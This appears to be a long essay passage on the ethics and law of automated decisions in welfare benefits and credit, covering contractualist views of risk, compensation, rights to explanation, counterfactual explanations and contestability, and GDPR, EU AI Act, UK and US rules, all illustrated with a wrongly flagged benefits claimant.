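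Rüger objects that the ex ante view makes too much depend on ignorance. In his example, a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes, 25 of them made of strong glass. He will either shoot the person in the weak box, who will die, or shoot at the other 25, whom flying glass will slightly disfigure. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists spare her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak one. Suppose death is worth 0, disfigurement 9.5 and escaping unharmed 10. Shooting at the weak box then has an expected value of 9.62 for each hostage, and shooting at the others 9.52. The ex ante view therefore lets the villain kill Zeta, although only what people can see has changed.

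The agency's claimants resemble the hostages in opaque boxes. Their records already exist and the model always gives the same result for the same record, so the wrongful flag on Nora is settled before the agency runs the model. Her "risk" reflects only that nobody has checked the result yet. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting a person's complaint only for objective risk, not for the decision-maker's ignorance, so Nora's complaint would seem to be discounted very little.

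Frick gives a partial answer, which Rüger also reports. If a test that would identify the children whom a vaccine cannot help is very expensive, doctors can tell each family that there are justifiable limits on what they should spend to find out. But this reply depends on the cost. When the answer is in payroll records that an agency already holds, as in HMRC's Child Benefit exercise, the agency must, by the same reasoning, check those records before it stops anyone's money.

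Scanlon originally took the ex post view, though he later changed his position and credited Frick's work. The view gives full weight to the person who ends up worst off, but it still favors the system over the caseworkers, even though the system's mistakes are concentrated on people like Nora. The worst outcome for an honest claimant is six weeks without money under either, and Scanlon lets the number of people affected break such ties. The system leaves 1,960 honest claimants in that position, compared with 3,000 under the caseworkers.

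The result changes once another option has a milder worst outcome, such as asking for payslips before suspending a payment. Nora can then object that the agency left her without money to save a little staff time. Fried thinks ex post objections would rule out too much, because nearly every useful activity will seriously harm someone. If that person could always veto it, the result would be what the economist and philosopher John Broome called "moral gridlock". Fried is writing about risks of physical injury, many of which nobody can remove without giving up the activity. A benefits agency, however, can usually prevent wrongful suspensions and still screen claims.

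Fried also objects that the ex ante view usually recommends whatever is best in total. She makes an exception for people who know beforehand that they face much greater risks than others, but thinks such cases are relatively rare because we seldom have that information. Automated screening makes them much more common, since an agency that knows the true outcomes for a sample of claimants can calculate the risk for each large group.

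Even if Nora had agreed to the rule, her agreement might not settle what the agency may do once it has her payslips. The philosopher Frances Kamm, whose example Fried discusses, would let a town's ambulances speed if this saves five patients for every pedestrian killed. But Kamm would not let the town forbid a driver to brake for a particular pedestrian, because by then the risk is no longer in that person's interest. Fried asks why the later moment should matter more, when the same person agreed to the policy earlier. The agency's case is easier than Kamm's, because five patients would die if the driver braked, while reading payslips takes only a little staff time. A claimant choosing beforehand would therefore have wanted the agency to read them.

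### The right to have injustice counted

Ronald Dworkin reaches a similar conclusion without asking what people would have agreed to. In "Principle, Policy, Procedure", an essay in *A Matter of Principle* (1985), he asks whether a right not to be punished when innocent implies a right to the most accurate trial possible. If juries of 25 made slightly fewer mistakes than juries of 12, keeping juries at 12 would save money and lead to some wrongful convictions. Dworkin denies that this violates anyone's rights, because otherwise a state could never spend money on roads while a more accurate trial was still possible.

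Dworkin also rejects ordinary cost-benefit analysis. A wrongly punished person suffers *bare harm*, such as pain or lost liberty, and also *moral harm*, the further injury of being treated unjustly. Moral harm is objective, so it occurs even if nobody discovers the mistake. A calculation that counts only suffering and savings leaves it out. He therefore recognizes a right to procedures that give the risk of moral harm its proper importance, and a second right to procedures that weigh that risk consistently with the rest of the community's law.

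Dworkin supports the agency's argument up to a point. He compares applying a fair rule to someone with holding them to a coin toss they had reasonably accepted. If the rule treated everyone as equals when the state adopted it, enforcing it against one person does not have to pass the same test of fairness again. But he also says that no decision may deliberately impose a much greater risk of moral harm on some citizens than on others. He accepts that risks are never exactly equal, and objects mainly when the added risk to particular people is great. An agency that learns of the 11% and 1% rates and keeps its threshold anyway would struggle to meet that condition.

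Under his test, an agency's refusal to spend money on safeguards also matters. If a safeguard would prevent even a few injustices and costs nothing, leaving it out shows that the agency gives injustice almost no weight. HMRC's payroll check was not free, but HMRC could have weighed its cost against the harm of stopping honest families' payments. Nora has no right to perfect accuracy, but she can complain if the agency saved a few minutes per case by treating a wrongful suspension as a minor inconvenience.

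### What the agency still owes after a justified mistake

Suppose the agency holds everyone's risk at 2%, makes the reasonable checks and still wrongly suspends Nora's payment. She may still have a complaint about the suspension, even if she has none about the agency's adopting the rule, because the rule was meant to identify overpaid claimants and she is not one.

The agency owes Nora a correction, whether or not it acted wrongly, because she was entitled to the payment all along. Once it has seen her payslips, it can no longer excuse the error as an innocent mistake. Dworkin considers knowingly convicting an innocent person worse than doing so by accident, partly because it involves a lie. If the agency left a suspicion on Nora's file after she had disproved it, the error would become less like an accident and more like a lie.

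Compensation is harder to derive from what people would accept beforehand. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm to debris from an aeroplane. Ten million people live under flight paths, each with a one in a million chance of such an injury. Airlines could pay $500,000 to each injured person, or 50 cents to everyone at risk. Both schemes have the same expected value, so a person who cares only about expected value has no reason beforehand to prefer the first, and would choose the second if it paid a dollar. Endörfer calls it callous to tell Jeb afterwards that his 50 cents settled the matter.

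In the same way, if a wrongful suspension costs an honest claimant £600 in fees and borrowing, a 2% risk of one has an expected cost of £12. The agency would spend £1,176,000 whether it paid £12 to all 98,000 honest claimants or £600 to the 1,960 it harmed. Few people would think that paying Nora £12 in advance answered her claim.

A defender of the ex ante view can reply that people dislike risk and would rather have the larger payment if things go wrong. Endörfer answers that a somewhat larger payment in advance would offset an ordinary dislike of risk. That may be true of people with savings, but someone who would miss the rent has a much stronger reason to prefer £600 when she needs it. The defender's reply is therefore stronger for benefit claimants than for most people who live under flight paths.

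Endörfer also considers a general duty to help people in serious need. Jeb is still much worse off than he needs to be if this duty covers only emergency help. If it is as generous as full compensation, it also removes the main objection to the ex post view, because the person harmed no longer has such a strong reason to reject air travel. Prompt, full compensation would likewise make the agency's screening easier to justify on either view. HMRC's average payment of about £63 would have this effect only if the typical loss was equally small.

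Endörfer mentions that people like Jeb may be owed an apology as well as money. The agency need not apologize for screening claims if it had good reason to adopt the rule and followed it carefully. But it can still acknowledge that Nora reported her earnings correctly and that its decision caused her loss, instead of silently reinstating her.

### Punishing, withdrawing a benefit and choosing whom to inspect

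Average accuracy does least to justify a decision when the agency is punishing someone. When the agency penalizes Nora for fraud, it accuses her of doing something wrong, and if she did not, the accusation is false as well as harmful to her. Error rates can help a state choose between procedures that examine each person's conduct, such as juries of different sizes, but they cannot replace that examination. A score that is wrong about 52% of the people it flags would be a very poor basis for a penalty. If the state punishes someone by mistake, it owes them a public withdrawal of the accusation as well as compensation.

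Withdrawing a benefit can be unjust even when it accuses no one of wrongdoing. Dworkin contrasts it with building a road through a pleasant view. Nobody has a right that the government not build the road, so officials may weigh gains and losses both in deciding whether to build it and in choosing their procedures. But once a legislature has said who is entitled to a benefit, those people have a right to it, and withdrawing it by mistake does them moral harm. Dworkin does not infer that every claimant must have a full hearing before a withdrawal. Average accuracy can therefore help to justify a modest procedure, provided that the agency takes the injustice of a mistake into account and corrects mistakes quickly.

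A bank that refuses a loan is more like the road builder, because an applicant usually has no prior right to the money. A low error rate may be enough to justify the refusal if the applicant can easily go to another lender. It is a weaker justification when every bank uses the same model, or when the refusal rests on a false record that the bank could have corrected.

The argument from average accuracy works best for choosing whom to inspect. If a flag means only that an official reads Nora's file while her payments continue, a mistake does her little harm, and she benefits like everyone else from a scheme that recovers overpayments cheaply. The agency would owe her a quick end to the review and perhaps a short explanation, but hardly compensation. But small burdens add up if monthly screening keeps flagging the same people. If each review takes Nora an afternoon, the agency should at least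 record that her last payslips were in order, so that the same earnings pattern does not trigger another review next month.

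## What an explanation must contain for a decision to be contested

Even if the agency can defend its screening in general, Nora still has to get her own payment back. That takes *contestation*, which means challenging a decision about oneself before someone who can change it. She can hardly begin without knowing what the agency thinks is wrong with her claim, so she asks for an explanation. The word "explanation" covers several different things, some of which would be little use to her.

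### Four answers to "why?"

Suppose the benefit pays £900 a month, minus 50p for every pound earned, and the agency may suspend a payment only if it has overpaid the claimant. Nora earned £800 in March and correctly received £500. The agency could give her four kinds of answer.

| Kind of explanation | Question | What the agency might tell Nora |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the model | How does the system work in general? | It compares each claim with past overpaid claims and flags scores above 40%. |
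| Cause of the output | What produced this score? | Her varying earnings added 25 points and her house move 9 to a starting score of 7, making 41%. |
| Counterfactual | What would have changed the result? | With slightly steadier earnings, she would have scored below 40%. |
| Normative explanation | Why was the decision right under the rule? | She earned £1,000 in March, not £800, so the agency paid her £100 too much. |

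A *normative explanation* justifies a decision by the rule that applies to it. The agency could describe the model, list the causes of Nora's score and give the counterfactual, all truthfully and in full, and still be unable to give a true normative explanation, because she earned £800 and there was no overpayment. The benefit rules concern her earnings and her award, whereas the other answers concern her score. An official who found a payslip for £1,000 could therefore justify recovering £100 without knowing anything about the model.

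Someone contesting a decision needs information about her own case, which the system's 97.8% accuracy does not provide, and she usually has to find the error herself. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) treats reliability as a reason for using a model on a whole population. Experts establish reliability from the model's track record, and the public needs assurance that they have done so properly. *Explanation < Justification* (Gillis and Simons) argues that the right form of explanation depends on who is justifying what to whom. Here, the agency has to justify a suspension to the person it affects.

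### The argument from self-advocacy

In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a model for rating teachers that schools used in deciding whom to fire. Teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh 2022) uses this case in a five-premise argument that people have a moral right to an explanation.

1. A right limits what decision-makers may do. It is justified if it protects an important and widespread interest from a real threat, does so better than the alternatives, and has a tolerable cost.
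2. People have such an interest in *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to represent their interests to decision-makers, plan around the rules and get mistakes corrected. It is especially important in hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid.
3. Opaque algorithms and opaque bureaucracies threaten this interest.
4. Explanations protect it better than mere evidence of wrongdoing does.
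5. Institutions can provide useful explanations at a tolerable cost.

The second premise fits a welfare agency well, since Nora cannot claim the benefit elsewhere. The fourth is more doubtful. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, a man with bipolar disorder whom several employers rejected for low-skill jobs after personality tests. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Evidence alone seems to have been enough for a complaint in this case, but Vredenburgh replies that most people do not have a father with legal training. They would not see the score as grounds for complaint unless the employer explained why it considered the test relevant. This reply is convincing when someone wants to challenge a criterion. When the dispute is about a fact, such as Nora's earnings in March, a payslip can settle it without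 an explanation of why irregular earnings raise a score.

The fifth premise faces a dilemma. Simple explanations may be too vague to use, while explanations tailored to each person may cost too much. Vredenburgh would require only a high-level statement of the rules and the reasons for them, and free expert help in using it. Her example is an Australian system that looked for welfare debts by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for six months and nothing for the other six would appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight all year, and so to have claimed too much while out of work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could show that their debt notices were wrong without a separate explanation for each.

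That worked because the mistake was in the method itself and took only one sentence to describe. A summary of a model with dozens of features would not tell Nora whether her award was correct, and the free experts would help her more. When Indiana automated its welfare eligibility process, people received notices citing "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker to tell them which document or signature was missing. Vredenburgh adds that where an institution distributes serious harms or entitlements, the right rules out procedures so opaque that people have no opportunity to learn how to comply.

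### Whether anyone can supply the reasons

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that institutions can deliver what a right to explanation promises. One can partly explain an event by naming a *difference-maker*, a factor without which it would not have happened. A bank might truthfully tell an applicant that her short loan history made the difference. But she may also need to know the reason loan history counts, such as whether it indicates responsible borrowing or merely goes with being well off. Taylor compares asking an automated system for its reasons to asking a cloud why it rained. Even difference-makers may be hard to extract from complex models, and the right would demand far more openness than anyone has required of bank managers. Taylor therefore recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes, such as whether they consistently favour the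 rich.

The objection about reasons is less damaging than it looks, because Vredenburgh wants the institution, not the software, to give the reasons. Taylor anticipates this reply, noting that institutions often keep their reasons secret too. But institutions can choose to disclose their reasons, and an agency that suspends a payment under a rule should be able to say why the rule allows the suspension. Judging outcomes is a good way to discover that people with irregular earnings receive 55% of the wrong flags, but it would not get Nora's money back, and Taylor accepts that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would protect individual autonomy.

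Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that the most plausible versions of such a right are superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to secure what people want from them. They grant that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right.

Nora's case supports them on explanations of the model, since her payslips prove the mistake however the score was produced. It does not support withholding the normative explanation, because she may send the wrong documents if the agency won't tell her which month it thinks it overpaid. Rarity is also a weak reason to deny a right. Access to a defence lawyer matters a great deal to the people who need one, even though most people never do.

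Cordasco and Véliz, writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, argue that self-advocacy cannot by itself support a general right to explanation, because requiring detailed explanations would make decisions worse. They are concerned with open-ended decisions, where the decision-maker must discover the right criteria along the way, as an employer might when looking for promising recruits. They think legality, fairness and trust can still justify a demand for explanation. Their objection has little force in Nora's case, because the benefit rules fix the criteria in advance and she complains that the agency has misapplied them.

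### A credit score and its counterfactuals

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to a person's record that would have led the model to the opposite decision. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed in 2017 that institutions give people such explanations, partly to help them contest decisions. They are cheap to compute, easy to understand and require only the model's outputs. The usual method looks for the smallest sufficient change:

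$$x_c = \arg\min_{x'} \lVert x' - x\rVert \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat d(x') \ne \hat d(x)$$

Here *x* is the person's record, *x*′ an altered record, *d̂* the model's decision and ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ the distance between the two records.

Suppose a bank gives applicants 2 points for every £1,000 of yearly income and 3 for every year at their address, and subtracts 4 for every £1,000 of debt. It lends to anyone with at least 40 points. Omar earns £26,000, has lived at his address for four years and, according to the bank's records, owes £9,000. His score is 52 + 12 − 36 = 28, and the bank tells him he needed £3,000 less debt.

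This helps him plan, because repaying £3,000 would bring him to exactly 40. Researchers call such guidance *recourse*. But he could also have reached 40 with £6,000 more income or four more years at his address. Which change counts as smallest depends on how the bank compares a year at an address with a pound of debt. Changes can also affect one another. If Omar moves house for a job that pays £6,000 more, he gains 12 points for income, loses 12 for his new address and still has 28 points.

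Even a correct reason can mislead someone trying to plan. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) warns that an applicant who hears only one of three disqualifying reasons may fix that problem, reapply and be refused again, losing time and benefits. It recommends that explanations of eligibility decisions name every reason or say that more than one applies.

The bank's message has a more basic weakness as a basis for contesting the refusal, because it assumes that both the record and the threshold are correct. Suppose Omar repaid £4,000 last year and really owes £5,000. His correct score is 52 + 12 − 20 = 44, so he should have received the loan. The statement that he needed £3,000 less debt is still true of the model and the record it used, but it omits the £9,000 figure that would have revealed the mistake. The statement would also be true if the bank's policy set the threshold at 25 and an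 employee had entered 40 by mistake.

*The explanation dialogues* (2025) reports that, in a study of European data protection law, most experts who examined a bank's explanations found them unhelpful for understanding the decision and unsuitable for assessing whether it was lawful.

### When a counterfactual can support a challenge

Huang and Grote define contestability as providing information on which a person can base a demand that a decision be revoked. They require only that the information be enough to trigger a review, even if it is not enough to overturn the decision. How well counterfactual explanations meet this standard depends on what went wrong.

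Counterfactual explanations are most useful for challenging discrimination. If an applicant learns that he would have had an interview had he been white, he has grounds to challenge the decision. But the features that matter for such a challenge are mostly ones that people can't easily change, so an explanation meant to help someone plan will probably leave them out. An employer could also choose whichever true counterfactual is least embarrassing, which is called *explanation hacking*. Testing one feature at a time isn't enough either, because changing someone's race or sex alone might make no difference while changing both would reverse the decision. The number of combinations to test rises from seven with three suspect features to 1,023 with ten.

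A model can also be accurate in general but rely on a pattern that does not fit a particular person. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan, for whom a hospital's model predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue. According to a counterfactual explanation, his score would be lower if he ate meat. This pattern is reasonable for most vegans, because their diets tend to contain less iron, but Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. He can use the counterfactual to identify which pattern to dispute, if he knows enough medicine to see why it doesn't apply to him.

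Counterfactuals are least useful for finding errors in the data. In another example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debt relative to her income. If the bank told her what ratio she needed, she could see that hers was already low enough, but nothing ensures that the bank would give her this particular counterfactual. It would be simpler for the bank to show her its records and ask whether they were correct.

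Huang and Grote conclude that counterfactual explanations are unlikely to be enough on their own. They propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from case workers who understand the model and the relevant rules. This would make explanation hacking harder and let people use what they know about themselves, although they might still ask the wrong questions.

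### Evidence that could overturn a decision

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) reach a similar conclusion more formally in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. They distinguish three decisions that the agency's single flag might seem to represent.

- The *normatively correct* decision depends on the truth, so it flags Nora only if the agency has overpaid her.
- The *epistemically correct* decision flags her if the true rate of overpayment among people with her features exceeds the threshold.
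- The *actual* decision flags her if the model's estimate, based on the record the agency holds, exceeds the threshold.

Suppose a counterfactual shows that the model would have cleared someone almost identical to Nora. If two people that similar should receive the same decision, the model must be wrong about one of them, but it may be wrong about the other person. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such a conflict shows only that there is an error somewhere near the person's record. They find similar or weaker limits for two other popular tools: LIME, which estimates how each feature pushes a score up or down, and Anchors, which looks for features that are enough to determine the result. They therefore recommend giving people three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision.

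One way to contest a decision is to present evidence of *incorrect feature values*. To allow this, an institution would show people the data it used and let them test corrected values on the model. If Omar proves that he owes £5,000, the bank's model gives him 44 points, and the bank could uphold its refusal only by doubting that model.

Another is evidence of *predictive multiplicity*, the disagreement between equally good models. Suppose the agency's development process could have produced 100 such models, of which 60 flag Nora and 40 clear her. Only one of these results is epistemically correct for her recorded features, so at least 40 of the models must be wrong. This disagreement is a good reason to review her case, though it doesn't prove that the agency paid her correctly.

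The third is *overruling evidence*, meaning relevant facts missing from the model's input, such as Nora's payslips. It can defeat a flag even when the model has assessed her recorded features perfectly. Freiesleben and colleagues offer a proof that taking account of more evidence never increases the expected number of mistakes, provided that the model uses it optimally. This is true for a threshold of 50%. At other thresholds the expected number can rise, but the expected total cannot if each type of mistake is weighted by the severity the threshold implies. The agency probably has no model that can weigh arbitrary documents, so an official has to read them.

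### Rights to verify, compare and test

People can often use *discovery* to make the other side hand over documents, but only after starting a lawsuit. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) proposes *evidentiary rights* that would let people obtain evidence earlier and without a lawyer. They could verify the data behind a decision, compare their treatment with that of similar people and test the model with altered inputs.

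After an adverse decision, a person would have 30 days to request access to a test version of the same model and could then query it up to 50 times. Stewart imagines Maria, a 58-year-old whom a hiring system rejects because her score of 0.42 is below the threshold of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 in the test version, her score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference, but the result would not automatically reverse the rejection. If an organisation failed to keep the relevant evidence, its absence would count against the organisation.

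Stewart supports the proposal with 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions, of which 120 had ended. People who obtained evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, compared with one of 11 for those who did not. Among those who obtained evidence, the success rate was about 94% whether the organisation had given a detailed explanation or none.

As Stewart acknowledges, these figures do not show that access causes success, because lawyers tend to take strong cases and defendants may settle when the evidence looks bad. In addition, only one person classified the cases. When access was unclear, that person counted it as partial if the plaintiffs could make specific, testable claims, so the measure of access partly reflects how strong a case already was. The argument that people need evidence to prove a mistake is more persuasive than the statistics.

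### Costs, gaming and trade secrets

Stewart expects few people to use these rights, citing about 8 million credit report disputes a year among 200 million American consumers, or 4%. At that rate, about 150 of the agency's 3,760 flagged claimants would ask for evidence. People whose income has just stopped would probably ask more often. But even if all 3,760 asked and each request cost £50, the total would be £188,000, far less than the £1,176,000 that wrongful suspensions cost honest claimants in the earlier example. Training many models to measure their disagreement would cost more, so the agency could reasonably start by showing people their records.

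More openness can also help people manipulate a system. Huang and Grote warn that privileged people can usually adjust more easily to what a model rewards, which could increase inequality. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* accepts that listing every reason for refusing access to a computer system can help an attacker probe its rules, but considers the harm of incomplete reasons more important when benefits are refused. In fraud detection, Stewart would let only licensed representatives run the tests, so Nora could not query the agency's model herself. Organisations might also cheat by making a model behave better during tests than in ordinary use. Stewart suggests unannounced audits and penalties to deter this.

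Letting people query the model protects trade secrets better than publishing it, but someone who makes enough queries may be able to reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. That risk justifies limiting queries, but not withholding the normative explanation. The agency can tell Nora that it believes she earned £1,000 in March, and show her the record, without revealing how the model calculates a score. At most, she would learn which records the agency checks. If the agency cannot name a month and an amount, it has not yet established an overpayment, however good its reasons for keeping the model secret.

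## Rights to explanation and challenge in European, British and American statutes

Whether Nora can force the agency to name a month and an amount depends partly on where she lives. Laws in Europe, Britain and the United States give people various rights to information, human review and correction. Some of these laws also require the system to be reliable, but in separate provisions, so an organisation cannot meet its duties to one person by showing that the system's error rate is low.

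### What the GDPR requires of a system and gives a person

Under recital 71 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that profiles people should use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures and minimise the risk of errors. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that guide courts in interpreting a law but create no duties by themselves. Recital 71 sets no maximum error rate, so an agency with a false positive rate of 2% could argue that this is low enough.

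The binding articles set out the individual's rights. Article 15 entitles Nora to a copy of her personal data, which would let her check what the agency has recorded about her earnings. If a system made the decision, she is also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 gives her the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on her.

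Under Article 22's three exceptions, an organisation may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if she has explicitly consented, or if the law authorises it. In the contract and consent cases, it must at least let her get a human to intervene, give her view and contest the decision. A benefits agency would usually rely on legal authorisation, for which Article 22 requires only "suitable measures" in the authorising law. Recital 71 lists human intervention, an explanation and a chance to challenge the decision among the safeguards for all three cases, but Nora would have to look to national law for the details.

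These articles cover much of what she may ask for: reasons, the records behind the decision, something like a hearing, and correction of false data. They do not entitle her to the same treatment as her colleague. The GDPR also provides compensation, but only for damage caused by a breach of its rules. If a lawful system wrongly flags an honest claimant, she may therefore get no compensation for the six weeks she spent without money.

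An organisation could try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the system recommends. The Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. According to *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion for the Austrian government, the court held that an automated score for a person's ability to pay is itself an automated decision if a lender's choice to enter, continue or end a contract depends heavily on it. By the same reasoning, Nora could argue that the flag was the real decision if officials suspended nearly everyone the agency's system flagged, but probably not if an official read her payslips before deciding.

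### A phone contract for ten euros a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the same court ruled on how much an organisation has to explain. A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. The agency told CK only that it had given certain social and demographic data about her equal weight. Yet the information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good.

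Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain its method. The company challenged the order, arguing that the method was a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. It then gave CK no further information, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough.

CK went to court again, and the judges in Vienna asked an expert what information she needed. The expert listed her personal data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said the company would also have to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify this information. Such a list could also have shown whether the company had treated similar people alike.

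The Court of Justice of the European Union held in February 2025 that Article 15 gives people a genuine right to an explanation of how the system worked and of its result in their case. Even if the system is complicated, the organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. In CK's case, if the judges in Vienna confirmed the contradiction, the company would have to explain why the real assessment differed from the result it had sent her.

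Sending someone a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court reasoned that the right is meant to help people understand the reasons for a decision so that they can express their view or contest it, and few could do that from an algorithm alone. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much different personal data would have changed the result.

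This is a counterfactual explanation, which can be true and still fail to reveal an error in the data, as in Omar's loan refusal. The court addresses this by separating the right to an explanation of the logic from the right to a copy of one's data, which is for checking its accuracy. Omar would therefore have to use both rights, and he would find the mistake only if he compared the bank's figure with his own papers.

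A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person requesting the explanation may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the court held that a country may not fix the outcome in advance. This protects companies from having to publish their models, but someone who suspects a false explanation may depend on an official to check it.

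The ruling strongly affirms the right to reasons, but enforcing that right can take too long for a claimant who cannot pay her rent. CK, whose dispute concerned a contract worth €120 a year, waited more than five years after her first court victory for this ruling, and the judges in Vienna still had to apply it.

### The proposal to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. One change would have let companies treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. This would have made automation easier to justify but kept the right to contest the result.

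Member state governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, then moved away from this idea. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi welcomed a compromise text that appeared to have dropped the changes to Article 22. Barczentewicz (2026), who wanted more reform, complained in June in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* that the Council was cutting back the legal changes while leaving more to regulators' interpretation. A compromise text is only a negotiating position, so the existing Article 22 continues to apply unless the Council and the European Parliament adopt an amendment.

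### Declared accuracy and explained decisions in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts the two kinds of assurance in separate parts. Under Article 15, high-risk systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and their providers must declare that level and the relevant accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. Those instructions go to the organisation that uses the system, so Nora would not necessarily see them. A provider that declared an overall accuracy of 97.8% would also tell the agency little about how often the system's flags are right.

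According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies when an organisation bases the decision on the output of a high-risk system from Annex III of the EU AI Act, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

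Wendehorst and Dorffner describe the right in Article 86 as the AI Act's only individual right in the strict sense. Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to decide whether to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim essential benefits, so Article 86 could cover Nora's suspension. It is also broader than Article 22 of the GDPR because it can apply when a human makes the final decision. In their view, it covers any use of a system that could substantially influence the outcome. It applies only where no other EU law provides the same right, so it mainly helps people subject to decisions that were not fully automated.

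Article 86 meets only the claim to reasons. An agency that had to state the main elements of its decision could hardly avoid saying which month it thought it had overpaid. But Nora would have to use other laws to get a hearing, access to the underlying records or a correction.

It is uncertain whether anyone can yet rely on the right to explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act. A part of the Digital Omnibus that became law in July 2026 postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. Under the amended timetable, which Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces, the Act has applied since 2 August 2026 apart from listed exceptions. The exceptions include Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the accuracy requirement in Article 15 and will not apply to Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX and is not listed as an exception.

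On a plain reading, Article 86 already applies. The reasons for the delay support this reading, because Recital 40 of the amendment, published on EUR-Lex, refers to missing technical standards and to national authorities that did not yet exist, and an agency does not need a technical standard to tell a claimant why it stopped her payments.

However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. An agency could therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk yet. Wendehorst and Dorffner, writing before the amendment, give this argument some support, because they think Article 86 does not cover a system that its provider has validly exempted under the classification rules. Nora could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list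 in Annex III, and that legislators could have said so if they had wanted to postpone that article. Her reading fits the timetable better, but she could not count on a court enforcing it before December 2027.

### Britain's change from a restriction to safeguards

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the British version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since 5 February 2026. An organisation no longer needs one of the three exceptions to fully automate a significant decision. The main remaining restrictions apply to sensitive data, such as health records, which an organisation can use in this way only with explicit consent or under certain legal conditions.

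In return, Article 22C requires safeguards for every significant decision that uses personal data and has no meaningful human involvement. The organisation must give the person information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards apply whether the organisation relies on a contract, consent or legal authority. Article 22C is clearer for a benefits claimant than the EU text, which leaves the safeguards for legally authorised decisions to other laws.

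Article 22C therefore meets the claim to a hearing reasonably well, but the claim to reasons less well. "Information about decisions" could mean a full explanation or little more than a notice that a system made the decision. Nora can still ask for her records under the British version of Article 15. *Dun & Bradstreet* does not bind British courts, though they may take it into account. Ministers can add to the safeguards through regulations that Parliament approves, and can specify that certain measures do not satisfy the requirements.

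Whether Article 22C applies depends largely on what counts as meaningful human involvement. An organisation must consider how far it reached the decision through profiling, but the statute gives no further test. Ministers can decide by regulation which cases qualify. The DWP could argue that its advances model falls outside Article 22C because an employee approves or declines each request. An agency that suspended payments automatically could not make that argument, even if it used a simple fixed rule instead of a learned model.

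Under a special regime for law enforcement, an authority can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting a criminal investigation, provided that it reconsiders the decision with meaningful human involvement as soon as reasonably practicable. The authority would then review a suspect's case without her being able to contribute to it.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

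The United States has no general federal law like the GDPR, but its rules on credit are older and in some ways more specific. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. Regulation B also sets a population-level standard for scoring systems that use age as a predictor. A lender may generally use such a system only if it is "demonstrably and statistically sound", which includes periodic checks that it still predicts well. Even then, the system may not count old age against an applicant.

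The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, issued two circulars on how the duty to give reasons applies to lenders that use complex models. In 2022 it stated that lenders could not excuse vague reasons by saying that their algorithms were too complicated to understand. In 2023 it added that they could not tick the closest reason on a sample form if that reason did not reflect the real one. The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents.

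The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, so lenders still owe specific reasons. But applicants can no longer cite the regulator's current position when a lender says its model is too complex to explain. In the EU, the rule that complexity does not excuse a failure to explain comes from a court judgment, which an agency cannot withdraw.

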